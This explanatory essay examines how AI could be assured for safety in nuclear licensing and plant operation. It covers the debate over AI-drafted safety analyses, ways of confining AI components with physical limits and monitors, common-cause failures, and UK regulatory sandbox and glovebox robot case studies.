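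The plan is fairly careful. The tool will write a preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test site in Idaho. The department has already approved a version written by people. Experts who had no part in that version will compare the two, and department staff will later hold a mock review. The team will also look for invented facts and inconsistent units, and check that the tool produces much the same content when run again. However, they will choose the sources for each section by consulting the approved document and the people who wrote it, so a tool could pass this test by reassembling an answer that people had already worked out.

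### What writing the analysis is for

The AI Now Institute rejects the idea that licensing is mainly about producing documents. In Guerra and Khlaaf's account, the documents record the work of people who asked what could go wrong, compared possible designs and decided how to prevent accidents. The organisation comes to understand its plant by doing that work. If a machine writes the analysis, the organisation may get a good document but gain very little understanding of the plant.

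An engineer writing the safety case for a robotic sorting arm has to explain why it cannot drop its load when the power fails. She looks up the brakes, finds that nobody has tested them after a year of wear, and talks to the maintenance crew. Her explanation is only two sentences long, but by the time she finishes it, she knows about the brakes, the crew knows that they matter, and someone has scheduled a test. A language model could write the same two sentences from the brake manufacturer's data sheet, but nobody would have noticed the missing test or scheduled one.

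Guerra and Khlaaf recall the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Several fairly minor equipment failures compounded, and the control-room staff, who lacked the information and training to understand what was happening, deliberately suspended their most essential safety system. An earlier official risk study had rated this type of accident as one of the most probable, but that knowledge had not reached the people who needed it. This supports Guerra and Khlaaf's view that a document is useless unless people absorb it, but it also shows that having people write the document does not guarantee that anyone will absorb it.

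This argument applies least to work like that of Everstar's tool, which moved an analysis from one agency's format to another's. That step probably teaches engineers less than any other part of the process, although someone still has to judge whether an argument that satisfied the first agency will satisfy the second. The argument for full assurance applies much more to a new design, where nobody has yet done the thinking.

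In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI throughout the permitting process, with no exception for easier jobs, because even tiny errors could lead to catastrophe.

### Experts check the drafts

Supporters reply that nobody proposes to submit an AI draft without human review. The Department of Energy sums up its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Nelli Babayan of Microsoft said in an interview that her company's tool produces a draft "created for human refinement", and that a person can go through each section and edit it as needed (Cyprus Mail, *Microsoft, US national lab tap AI to speed up nuclear power permitting*, 2025).

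The AI Now Institute answers that people tend to trust a machine's output over other sources, a habit known as automation bias. A subtle mistake in a fluent draft is hard to catch, and a missing hazard is harder still, because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Everstar's tool did report gaps in what an NRC application needs, but a hazard missing from the original analysis would not necessarily be among them. Guerra and Khlaaf add that a review thorough enough to overcome automation bias would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

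Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which leading models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. Both used models from 2024 or early 2025, and much better models have since replaced them. They also contrast the models' low scores with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear safety systems, but accuracy on factual questions is a different quantity from the probability that a safety system, such as a pump, starts when needed.

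The NASA research that Guerra and Khlaaf cite is stronger. In March 2025 two NASA researchers reviewed the literature on using language models to write or assess safety arguments. They found no good evidence that the models could do it, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise the work. They warned that the change in the human role "might set the human up to fail". Nobody had measured automation bias in this job either, so Guerra and Khlaaf's rejoinder is a reasonable suspicion but not yet a finding. By Guerra and Khlaaf's own principle, though, the companies selling the tools should test it.

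Adelard takes a milder view than the institute. In its route map for ONR, it lists language models that analyse or generate safety documents among the AI uses with minimal direct safety risk, but warns that the effects could be significant if nobody checks the output and that staff may lose skills over time. People can take a month to check a document before anything depends on it, which they can't do with a robot's grasp.

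### Would the present human work pass?

A regulator that refuses AI-written documents because they may contain mistakes ought to know how many mistakes people make, but neither side of the dispute gives a figure. Human review also has limits. Sinha Roy and colleagues report that the NRC spent over 250,000 staff hours on an application from the reactor company NuScale. The application involved about two million pages of documentation, more than any one person could have understood, and staff spent an average of roughly seven and a half minutes on each page.

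What matters for safety is the number of errors that survive the review:

surviving errors = errors in the draft × share that reviewers miss

Suppose a human team's draft contains ten serious errors and reviewers miss 20% of them, so two survive. If an AI draft has six errors but its fluent style leads reviewers to miss half, three survive and the AI draft is worse. If reviewers miss a quarter, an average of 1.5 survive and the AI draft is slightly better. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real miss rates by planting known errors in both kinds of draft and counting how many the reviewers catch. The Idaho plan does not include such an experiment, though it would test the central claim on each side.

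The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Banning AI drafts because they may contain errors holds AI to a standard that nobody has shown human drafts to meet. The argument about understanding is stronger, because people who write an analysis at least have the chance to learn from it. But instead of banning AI drafts, an operator could require its engineers to do the hazard analysis themselves and let AI handle the formatting, or ask them to defend the finished document in front of the regulator without AI.

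The NRC has not settled how it will treat such applications. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that officials told a workshop in September 2026 that a revised AI strategy was some months away and would cover 2027 and beyond. Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said the NRC's job was not to decide whether AI is good or bad. When an applicant uses AI, she said, the NRC needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". An applicant who could answer those questions would meet much of the institute's concern without a ban, though it will be difficult to decide how much evidence is enough.

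### Where failure would be serious

The case for full assurance has firmer technical support when the AI acts on a plant. Adelard calls the problems of specifying and testing an AI component "effectively insurmountable" with current techniques for all but the simplest applications. This finding implies that nobody yet has a suitable way to assure AI where a failure could do great harm and nothing else would catch it.

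Adelard limits this finding to the AI component and to present techniques. An operator may still be able to make a case for the whole system around that component, and Adelard expects some of today's difficulties to ease as research advances. Its route map for a research programme aims for regulators to accept the first AI systems in low-integrity uses within about one to five years, and for critical systems, such as those in control rooms, to become justifiable within three to ten. The pace depends on how much the industry wants AI. For safety-critical uses that an operator might still justify under ALARP, Adelard suggests restrictions such as using simpler models that people can understand and ruling out full autonomy without effective supervision. It notes that strict enough restrictions could remove any advantage over conventional equipment.

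ONR's sandbox addressed a narrower question and had a more encouraging result. Regulators and companies studied AI systems for two uses, reading X-ray images of welds and helping to sort intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste. Each system had a single task and did not keep learning in service. The participants drafted parts of a mock safety case, based on the claims that the requirements are clear enough, that the system meets them at the start and that it will continue to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approach would be incompatible with existing British regulation, but it adds that this is not a formal regulatory position and that everything depends on the detailed design. The two findings are compatible because British rules leave room for a safety case for such a system, but the engineers still have to produce the evidence.

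Nuclear News reports that participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's project found that explainability alone was not enough for uses with more serious safety consequences.

People who sort waste by hand would also fail some of these tests. Nobody can completely specify good sorting for them, or trace a bad decision through a worker's brain. Regulators accept human workers because the industry has long experience of the mistakes people make, and has designed training, procedures and physical barriers to deal with them. Workers also differ, so one may notice what another has missed.

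### Identical robots share their faults

Adelard notes that failures of AI components are in principle systematic, like other software faults. If one robot arm misjudges a kinked hose under yellow light, an identical arm running the same AI model will misjudge it too when it receives the same image. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault disables several pieces of equipment that were supposed to back each other up.

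Suppose a plant uses several checkers to look for dangerous items in the waste, and each misses 1 item in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same item falls a hundredfold with each extra checker. If some of their failures have a shared cause, it falls much less. A common rough estimate is

chance that all fail ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ

where *p* is the failure probability of one checker, *n* is the number of checkers and *β* is the share of failures that affect all of them together.

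| Share of failures in common | Two checkers all fail | Three checkers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 930 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Even when only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the third checker adds almost nothing. The bottom row is the realistic one for identical models given the same image. Using different models helps, but they may all have the same gaps if their developers trained them on the same pictures.

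A shared fault also makes a large fleet's safety record weaker evidence. Imagine 50 arms at different sites, each with a 2% chance a year of dropping a drum, so that the fleet averages one drop a year. If the causes are independent, the drops come one or two at a time and crews can deal with them. If every drop comes from a single flaw, triggered by something that reaches all the sites at once, such as a software update, the fleet may run for decades without a drop and then drop 50 drums in a week. Ten years without a drop would amount to 500 arm-years of good evidence if the causes were independent, but closer to ten years if the flaw were shared, even before accounting for the usual statistical limits on testing.

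The same problem could affect safety documents. The Department of Energy plans to add an AI reviewing agent that will check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before submission. If the agent runs on the same language model as the drafting tool, or on one with similar training, it may miss a hazard that the drafting tool also missed. If several reactor companies buy the same tool, that hazard could be missing from all their applications.

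## The case for confining AI inside a conventional safety system

People who want to confine AI inside a conventional safety system accept that nobody can yet prove a learned component reliable, so they design walls, locks and limits that keep the plant safe even when the AI is wrong. For example, a robot arm in a sealed steel cell cannot contaminate the corridor outside, whatever its software does. The safety case covers the whole system, and the operator gives the AI more authority in stages as they learn how it behaves.

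In its work for ONR, Adelard largely recommends this approach, although its doubts about learned components also support the case for full assurance. It expects any justification for using AI in a nuclear plant to be mainly about the system around the AI. The operator can claim that the plant tolerates the AI's failures, that other parts of the system stop those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. One robot may need all three claims, each for a different hazard.

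### When the AI can fail harmlessly

A small robot photographs the walls of an empty, sealed cell. It is too light to damage anything, carries nothing and cannot get out. The worst result of any route its software picks is a set of useless photographs, so nobody has to check that the route is safe.

To claim this, the operator must know everything the AI can do. Adelard gives several ways to limit that range. The component's design can allow only certain outputs, conventional software can cap them, or a physical stop can keep a valve from opening too far.

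The operator also has to show that every combination of permitted outputs is safe. Suppose an arm may carry up to 20 kg and move at up to 2 metres per second, beside drums that can withstand an impact of 15 joules. A load's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Ignoring the weight of the arm itself, a 5 kg load at full speed has 10 joules and a 20 kg load at half a metre per second has 2.5, so both are safe. But a 20 kg load at full speed has 40 joules and could break a drum, even though its weight and speed are both within the limits. A cap of 1.2 metres per second would make every load safe, but the arm would then move light objects more slowly than necessary.

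Harmlessness alone doesn't justify using AI. Adelard points out that even a random number generator would be safe within such limits. A robot that steered at random around the empty cell would endanger nobody, but it might keep photographing the same corner. ALARP therefore also requires the operator to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. This takes evidence about the AI's performance, though much less than a safety function would need. A few hundred trials could show that a robot usually photographs the right wall, but not that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

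### When something else prevents the harm

Most useful robots can do some damage. The hypothetical sorting arm could crush a container, so its designers might add a force limiter, a steel stop, or a runtime monitor, which is a separate device or program that tracks the arm and intervenes when the arm nears a limit. Much of the safety case then depends on equipment that engineers already know how to assure.

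The AI's error rate still matters. Suppose the arm makes 20,000 picks a year and chooses a dangerously hard grip once in 100 picks, while the limiter fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the expected number of dangerous grips that get through is

20,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 a year

That is one every five years. If the AI made the same mistake once in 10,000 picks, it would be one every 500 years. The limiter is equally good in both cases, but the worse AI relies on it 200 times a year instead of twice. Adelard's route map raises a related concern about AI that has no safety function, since frequent failures or false alarms can strain other equipment and staff.

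The design must also cover what happens after the limiter acts. A conventional backup usually cannot do the AI's job, so Adelard expects a person to take control in most cases. An arm can often stop, but if it is holding a leaking drum, the plant is not yet in a safe state.

### When the AI removes a larger risk

Some hazards will remain after the designers have added every reasonable limit. The operator can then argue that the AI removes a greater risk. For example, the sorting arm spares workers 16 person-millisieverts of radiation a year. Adelard adds that the operator must include the risk of recovering from a failure.

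Suppose a crew has to enter the cell whenever the arm jams, and receives a combined dose of 4 person-millisieverts each time. If the arm jams once a year, it still saves 12 person-millisieverts, but if it jams four times it saves nothing, even without an accident. A winch that pulls a jammed arm out from behind the shielding might therefore help the safety case more than a better AI model would.

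### How the balance depends on the job

AI may bring the largest benefits when it does work that would be impractical for people or conventional machines, such as running a large fleet of clean-up vehicles. Adelard expects these uses to be the hardest to validate too. No person or conventional machine can take over when the AI fails, and perhaps nobody can tell that it has failed. Replacing one large vehicle with several small ones makes each crash less serious, but a shared fault could stop them all. Using different AI models might reduce that danger, but Adelard warns that the vehicles would then interact unpredictably.

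AI can also improve on an existing method, for example by planning an arm's movements to put less stress on its joints. The old planner is available as a backup, and fixed limits can keep the AI's plans within a range engineers know to be safe. But because the old planner already works, the operator has to explain why a better one justifies the risk of new kinds of failure. Adelard thinks a marginal improvement in some situations is unlikely to be enough. The case is stronger for using AI to detect early signs of a fault while the existing protection stays in place, because a missed warning leaves the plant no worse off than before. Too many false alarms could still cancel the benefit by causing unnecessary shutdowns.

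When AI replaces a person in a dangerous place, removing the person from the danger, such as radiation, is already a benefit, so the AI does not have to do the job better than the person did. Adelard thinks the risk may be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) if a failure has negligible consequences and recovering from it is no more dangerous than doing the original job by hand. If a failure could do far more harm than doing the job by hand, the operator would probably need more confidence in the AI than anyone can now provide.

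AI can also work alongside the person and raise an alert when the two disagree. It always gives the same answer to the same input, which could help with monotonous work where people make slips. Adelard would leave the final decision to the person. It warns that staff may ignore alerts they distrust, or may lose their own skill if they rely on the alerts too much.

### Widening the AI's authority by stages

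Besides its ratings for autonomy, Adelard's route map rates the relative risk of an AI system by what a failure would do and whether anyone or anything would detect it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

Confining an AI system can lower its rating in this table. A sorting arm that works beside drums of dangerous waste and makes plausible mistakes that nobody notices might be rated high. If the operator moves the drums behind a wall, so that a mistake has only a minor effect, the rating falls to medium. A detector that reliably catches the mistakes would bring it down to low. Before the operator places an AI system in the left-hand column, Adelard wants a solid argument that the system does not interfere with the safety functions.

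The route map proposes four stages of deployment:

| Stage | Example | What the operator mainly has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting when parts will need replacing | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Some safety risk, which the surrounding system can limit | AI that adjusts equipment within hard limits | Guards and monitors will stop its dangerous failures |
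| Some safety risk, which is hard to limit | An autonomous system with a safe state to fall back on, and a simpler model that can veto its decisions | The consequences of failure are low enough to tolerate |
| Safety-critical, under tight restrictions | A critical function that uses a model people can understand, under effective supervision | The AI removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is ALARP |

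Adelard wants research on all four stages to proceed at once, while operators start with the simpler and less critical systems and learn from them. It does not treat the stages as rigid levels of difficulty, because their difficulty depends heavily on how well people can understand and test the particular AI model.

An accident record alone does not justify moving from one stage to the next. An arm may work behind a wall for five years without an accident, but the wall could prevent accidents even if the arm moved at random. Before removing the wall, the operator needs a record of the AI's own mistakes, including those the wall made harmless. Even that record would cover only the waste and lighting inside the cell, so it would be weaker evidence about a wider operating domain.

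ONR suggests something similar for early operation. An operator could begin with strict controls, measure how often the AI gives false alarms and how often it misses something, and later relax any controls that prove unnecessary. The designers would have to plan for this from the start, because a plant built around one set of controls may be hard to alter.

### The UK sandbox of 2025–26

British regulators and companies have worked through what a safety case for AI of this kind might contain. With funding from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, ONR led a regulatory sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026, following a pilot in 2023. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator also took part. The industrial participants were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building Hinkley Point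 C. According to ONR's announcement, more than 20 people from ten organisations participated.

The project explicitly aimed to speed up safe deployment. The regulators wanted to move gradually from uses with little autonomy and small consequences towards the middle of the four-box grid they had published with their American and Canadian counterparts. In a series of workshops, participants asked what evidence each claim in their mock safety cases would need and whether anyone was likely to have it. They also compared the AI with conventional methods.

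One use was the inspection of welds, where a missed defect could eventually let radioactive material leak. In the proposed system, one AI component identifies which X-ray images show a defect, and another decides which defects require action. A qualified radiographer reviews every image with an actionable defect but only periodically checks the images that the AI has cleared.

The target, which ONR gives as the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence. A test on 29 independent, representative defects with no misses would just meet it, because a system that detects only 90% of defects would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 29. Even 29 good examples may be hard to collect, since careful manufacturing leaves few defects to photograph. The developers also trained and tested the models without any images of normal welds, so their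 tests could not measure how often the system would flag a sound weld as defective.

The radiographer's review catches false alarms much better than missed defects. Suppose a project has 50 welds with actionable defects and the AI finds 45. The radiographer will see all 45, along with any false alarms. If she checks one cleared image in 20, she will probably see none of the five that the AI missed. Human inspection to the same standard might also miss five, so the AI would not necessarily make the plant less safe, but other safeguards must protect against those defects. ONR says that both uses belong to a wider design in which several independent layers of protection must fail before any harm occurs.

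The other use, waste, covered two tasks. In one, AI analyses video of falling drops of sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is from how each drop deforms, and advises staff how far to fill a storage skip. The staff make the decision. The provisional target is to judge at least two drops correctly in every set of three. Taking the majority result could then correct one wrong reading, although a dirty lens might make all three wrong. The developers had not yet created the training data. Sellafield has published an estimate that this application could save £100 million to £500 million.

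In the other task, AI picks out particular items from mixed waste by sight, and a conventional gamma detector then measures their radioactivity. ONR reports that the current manual process puts no waste in the wrong category, and the developers want to match that while working faster. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items.

Whether 80% is good enough depends on what happens to the items the AI misses. Suppose all the waste goes to the more secure and more expensive store for intermediate-level waste unless the AI identifies an item as low-level. A low-level item that the AI misses then takes up expensive space but endangers nobody, and the gamma detector checks each chosen item before it leaves for cheaper disposal. If the waste instead goes to low-level disposal unless the AI identifies an item as intermediate-level, each missed item goes to the wrong place, and a detector that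 checks only the chosen items can't catch the error. The AI and the detector are the same in both arrangements, but only the first confines the AI well. More generally, Adelard argues that designers can often bias an AI system towards the safer mistake, as when a face-recognition lock refuses entry in doubtful cases.

### What the sandbox found

ONR saw no fundamental conflict with British regulation, perhaps partly because in some of the applications AI played only a modest part and other steps in the work partly made up for its possible failures. ONR also reports signs that suitable system designs may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety for some uses of AI. This supports confinement, though only in general terms.

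The mock safety cases also exposed some difficulties. If the requirements are incomplete, risk assessors have no clear basis for deciding what counts as a failure. An operator who moves a working AI system to another job must reassess its safety case, because the old training data may not suit the new job. The operator stays legally responsible even when a contractor supplies the AI, but the contractor's intellectual property may make the necessary evidence hard to obtain.

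Each safety case also had to claim that the system would remain acceptable in future. ONR thinks that not every change should require complete revalidation, and recommends a method for deciding how much retesting each change needs. Adelard demands full retesting after any retraining, which is compatible with ONR's view if reduced retesting is allowed only for changes elsewhere in the system. Even then, someone has to show that a new camera or lamp does not alter the images enough to affect the AI.

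ONR based these findings on limited information about two specific uses, and the industrial partners gave only limited input to the report because time was short. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will assess any real application. In its announcement, ONR goes further and claims the project demonstrated that "a wider range of AI uses can be pursued safely", but workshops can show only that an argument is plausible, not that a finished system is safe.

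Both uses were also narrow, since each AI component had a single task and did not learn in service. A person can check an X-ray to see whether the AI has found a real defect. It is much harder to check an arm that plans a long sequence of moves through a heap of waste, so the sandbox offers little support for giving such an arm more freedom.

### When the limits remove the benefit

Adelard points out that one of the main attractions of AI is that it can handle situations that are new to it. Restricting the AI to inputs that engineers had already tested would be reassuring, but it would give up most of that benefit.

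Take the workers' 20 person-millisieverts a year again, and suppose that each machine reduces this dose in proportion to the share of the waste it sorts:

| Method | Share of waste sorted by machine | Dose avoided each year (person-millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| AI arm with few limits | 80% | 16 |
| AI arm with tight limits | 40% | 8 |
| Conventional machine | 30% | 6 |

The tightly limited arm avoids 8 person-millisieverts, but a conventional machine would avoid 6 without a learned component. That leaves a benefit of only 2 person-millisieverts to justify the AI's extra risks. An operator might do better to buy the conventional machine, or to spend the money on thicker walls that would let the AI arm work with fewer limits.

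### When the limits miss the hazard

Limits on an AI's output can prevent harmful actions, but they cannot make the AI act when it should. For example, a steel stop that keeps a robot arm away from a drum is no help when an inspection system overlooks a crack. If the AI's job is to notice danger, the operator needs another way to find what it misses.

The operator also has to show that the limits cover every way in which the AI could cause harm. A robot arm handling waste that contains plutonium could obey its limits on speed, force and reach, and put each item in a permitted place. Over several weeks, it could still gather enough plutonium in one corner to start a nuclear chain reaction if nobody had limited the total. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could list all the possible sequences of actions of a fully autonomous system. A limit on the total amount of plutonium in the cell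 would avoid the need for such a list, because it would prevent a dangerous build-up whatever the sequence of moves, but the engineers would still have to recognise the hazard in advance.

Information is harder to confine than movement. An AI program that analyses maintenance records may have no connection to the reactor's controls, but an engineer could still leave a failing pump in service after believing the program's wrong diagnosis. Adelard therefore does not accept the lack of a connection as proof of independence. The operator also has to consider what people will do with the program's output, even at the first stage of deployment, where the direct risk is lowest.

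## Two nuclear robots and the safety cases written for them

British engineers have worked through safety cases for two AI-guided robots in enough detail to show where such arguments succeed and fail. One robot is an arm that handles nuclear material inside a sealed cabinet, and the other surveys a pond of spent fuel. Both cases are exercises, and neither authorised anyone to operate a robot. The cabinet exists, but its AI was hypothetical, as was the entire pond robot.

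### An arm in a glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with thick gloves fixed into its wall, so that people can handle radioactive material without touching it. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) describes a common job in which workers open an old canister, tip its contents into the glovebox, and only then learn what the items are and how contaminated they are. They sort the items by disposal route, cut up the large ones and repack everything. Nobody can specify the whole job in advance, so AI looks attractive here.

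The most serious accident is a breach of the glovebox. A robot can reach into an existing glovebox through one of the ports, wearing a sleeve that limits contamination of the arm and helps keep the box sealed. A bad grip on sharp metal, which in most settings would only scratch the arm, could tear the sleeve or even open the containment. In a purpose-built glovebox, the robots sit inside, where radiation slowly damages them. Either kind of robot might also drop an item or put it in the wrong category of waste.

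Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin want robots that can notice and correct their own mistakes, as people do. In their simplified example, a robot fails at 5% of its tasks and at 5% of its attempts to recover, so only 0.25% of tasks end in failure, assuming the two failures are independent. But gloveboxes often have small or clouded windows, and if a clouded window causes an error in locating an object, the same error may well recur on the second attempt. Recovery is valuable for dropped tools and clumsy grasps, but much less so for a torn sleeve, the most important accident to prevent, because trying again doesn't help once the sleeve is torn.

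### SACE, the method for the whole robot

Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, imagined an AI system controlling a real glovebox with two robot arms, built to test the remote processing of low-activity samples. The AI would locate a sample using wide-angle cameras on the box and a close-up camera on the end of the arm, then decide how to identify, cut, clean and pack it. The team came from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the engineering company AtkinsRéalis and the University of York.

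They followed a York method called SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments. SACE runs alongside ordinary safety engineering and covers the extra hazards that arise when a machine makes decisions.

In the first stage, engineers define the operating context: the conditions inside the box, the decisions the AI may make, and the situations in which it will have to make them. The team found that changing the description of any one of these forced changes to the others, so they often had to rewrite a document that looked finished. They left broken equipment out of this stage because a conventional failure analysis already covers it.

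In the second stage, engineers search for hazardous scenarios. For each decision the AI must make, they list its possible actions and compare the real state of the box with the system's estimate of it. For example, the arm might be gripping a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached. The system can stop if it detects the error, but if it has identified the tool as the right one, it carries on and may damage the object or spread contamination around the box.

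The number of scenarios in this analysis grows quickly. Ten decisions with four options each, five ways for the system to be mistaken and six sets of conditions would give 1,200 scenarios. Mulvana and colleagues rated the outcomes by severity and concentrated on those that could hurt someone. The sealed box helped because its lighting, pressure and humidity are easy to control. It also limited the possible injuries to cuts, indirect exposure to radiation and, after a complete system failure, direct exposure.

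In the third stage, engineers turn the hazardous scenarios into rules for the whole system. In one scenario, the arm carried an object towards its own mounting frame without changing course, which could damage the frame and breach the box. The team's rule was that the arm must keep a safe distance from the frame while moving. Someone still has to set that distance in centimetres and decide how the arm will locate the frame. If the frame never moves, engineers can put its position into conventional software or fit a mechanical stop. If the arm has to find the frame with its cameras, the rule becomes a requirement on a learned component, and it is much harder to prove that the component meets it.

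In SACE's five later stages, engineers break the rules down into requirements on each part, justify the design, plan for hazardous failures, deal with operation outside the intended context, and verify the finished system. Mulvana and colleagues had completed the first two stages and drafted rules for the third. They judged the project to be about 40% complete, with most of the effort in the first three stages.

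### What the glovebox team found hard

The full job was too big to analyse, so the team narrowed it to four tasks: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, classifying it and preparing to cut it. They argued that travelling and grasping are representative of many other activities, which is reasonable, but it leaves some of the robot's tasks with no hazard analysis.

They also had no systematic way to show that their list of hazards was complete. SACE requires engineers to validate the output of each stage but, according to Mulvana and colleagues, offers no specific guidance on how to do it. The team relied on peer review, which is a normal and decent engineering practice, but colleagues can easily miss the same hazards. This gap is important because everything later in the safety case depends on the list, though the paper mentions it only briefly.

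The team also concluded that engineers cannot apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the safety analysis should shape the design. Yet their own glovebox already existed, and they expect few nuclear systems to be designed from scratch. They suggest letting engineers consider known hardware in the early stages, which would shorten the list of scenarios. This could also tempt an operator to write the analysis to fit a machine it has already bought.

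The extra work would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first. In a significant number of cases, the team found that the AI's decisions were unnecessary because a fixed, pre-programmed routine could easily do the same job. They warned that adding AI could at worst "objectively add unsafety" to a sound system. This is perhaps the paper's most useful finding for an operator who has to satisfy ALARP. Removing a decision from the AI also removes a set of scenarios from the safety case.

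### AMLAS, the method for the learned component

For the camera software, Mulvana and colleagues recommend a second York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which has six stages. Engineers first decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, then turn this into requirements that a developer can test. For example, "Don't breach the box" might become a limit on the software's error in locating a sharp edge.

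The third stage concerns data. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, say that training data should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For a glovebox, relevant pictures would come from the same type of camera as the installed one, and accurate pictures would have the right labels. A balanced set would not consist mostly of gloves with a handful of blades, and a complete one would include clouded windows and poor light. Developers train and test the model in the fourth stage, other people verify it in the fifth, and engineers install it in the system and record any errors it makes in the sixth.

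This sequence suits software that learns from labelled pictures. It suits reinforcement learning less well, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. There is no fixed set of examples to inspect, because the system generates its own experience as it acts. Imrie and colleagues therefore adapted AMLAS so that the third stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they build the system.

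The method was tested on a simulated delivery vehicle, which had to reach a goal without running out of energy, hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones.

| | Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' test, 500 random trials | Verifiers' test, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
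| Average time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The developers thought the vehicle was ready, but the verifiers used the hidden plan and found that it struggled when it started close to the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the third stage. The random trials are weaker evidence than they look, because the time limit applied to each mission but the teams compared it with an average. An average of 16 steps could include many missions that lasted 25 or 30, so even the two passing results do not show that the vehicle met the requirement. The target of a 60% success rate was also easy to meet. It was suitable for a demonstration but far below what an operator would want from an arm holding radioactive material.

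### York's test rig

York researchers applied reinforcement learning to a physical arm in the AID project (Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning). *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a rig with an industrial arm, a two-fingered gripper and a 3D camera on each side of a mock glovebox. The team printed imitation fuel pellets and put up a makeshift glass wall to cause visual problems. The AI needs a very large number of attempts to learn, so they also built a copy of the rig in a simulator. The safety argument therefore has to include evidence that the simulator's physics and layout match the real rig.

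The researchers carried out two hazard analyses, one of the system's functions and one of its software, and derived safety requirements from them. The arm must classify objects correctly, put them in the right place, handle them safely, finish its tasks reliably, and preserve the glovebox and the arrangement of things inside it.

Those requirements are based on the assumption that someone has already untangled the objects before the arm touches them, which removes one of the harder parts of sorting real waste. Another assumption is that the autonomous system is solely responsible for safety, with no manual correction or outside sensors. This second assumption makes the research test demanding, but almost nobody would propose such an arrangement for a working plant.

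By June 2025 the main results were the safety requirements, the rig and its simulated copy, and a first application of AMLAS to the arm, with a fuller one to follow. Imrie and Stefanakos give no success or failure rates for the physical arm, so their account is better evidence for the method than for the arm itself. They defend deliberately testing a system until it fails, because knowing when it fails strengthens the safety argument. At a workshop the team held, people from industry, universities and regulators broadly agreed that progress would require work across the sector, and showed interest in a demonstration project covering every step.

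### What the 2023 sandbox concluded

In 2023, regulators and companies discussed a tougher version of the glovebox that would process highly radioactive material. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* covers two ways of using it. In one, a person controls the arms remotely while the AI pushes back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the AI carries out the whole job and a person supervises from a distance.

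The group did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on the AI component. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed, and participants feared that a number would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could have serious consequences, they recommended assuming that the AI's probability of failure is 1.

That assumption means the rest of the system has to be more reliable. Suppose a plant will tolerate one breach in 10,000 years. If engineers could show that the arm strikes the wall hard only once in 100 years, the wall could be allowed to fail under 1 hard blow in 100. If they have to assume a hard blow every year, it can be allowed to fail under only 1 in 10,000. The group therefore mainly wanted to replace the ordinary glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. Another option was to use a weaker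 arm. They also suggested that conventional software could check the arm's movements one short step at a time.

A strong wall does not prevent sorting mistakes, because a wrongly labelled package leaves through the proper exit. For these mistakes, the group's suggestion that an operator might check the output instead of the process seems more promising. For instance, a gamma detector could measure every package before it leaves. But such a detector would not deal with a dangerous arrangement of material inside the box. One participant asked whether the arm might be strong enough to change the form of the material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to start. The question appears in the group's first list of ideas, but the findings include no answer.

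ONR and the Environment Agency stress that none of these findings is a formal regulatory position. Taken together, the glovebox studies remove or restrict much of what makes AI appealing:

| Ability | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Passing items out of the box unaided | Mulvana and colleagues considered this infeasible with present technology |
| Learning during use | The sandbox group would lock the algorithm and control every modification |
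| Moving freely at full strength | The group wanted a stronger containment or a weaker arm, and suggested checks on each movement |
| Moving to a new job | The group would assume that the old training data is inadequate unless someone shows otherwise |
| Sorting a tangled heap | The AID team assumed that the objects are already separate |

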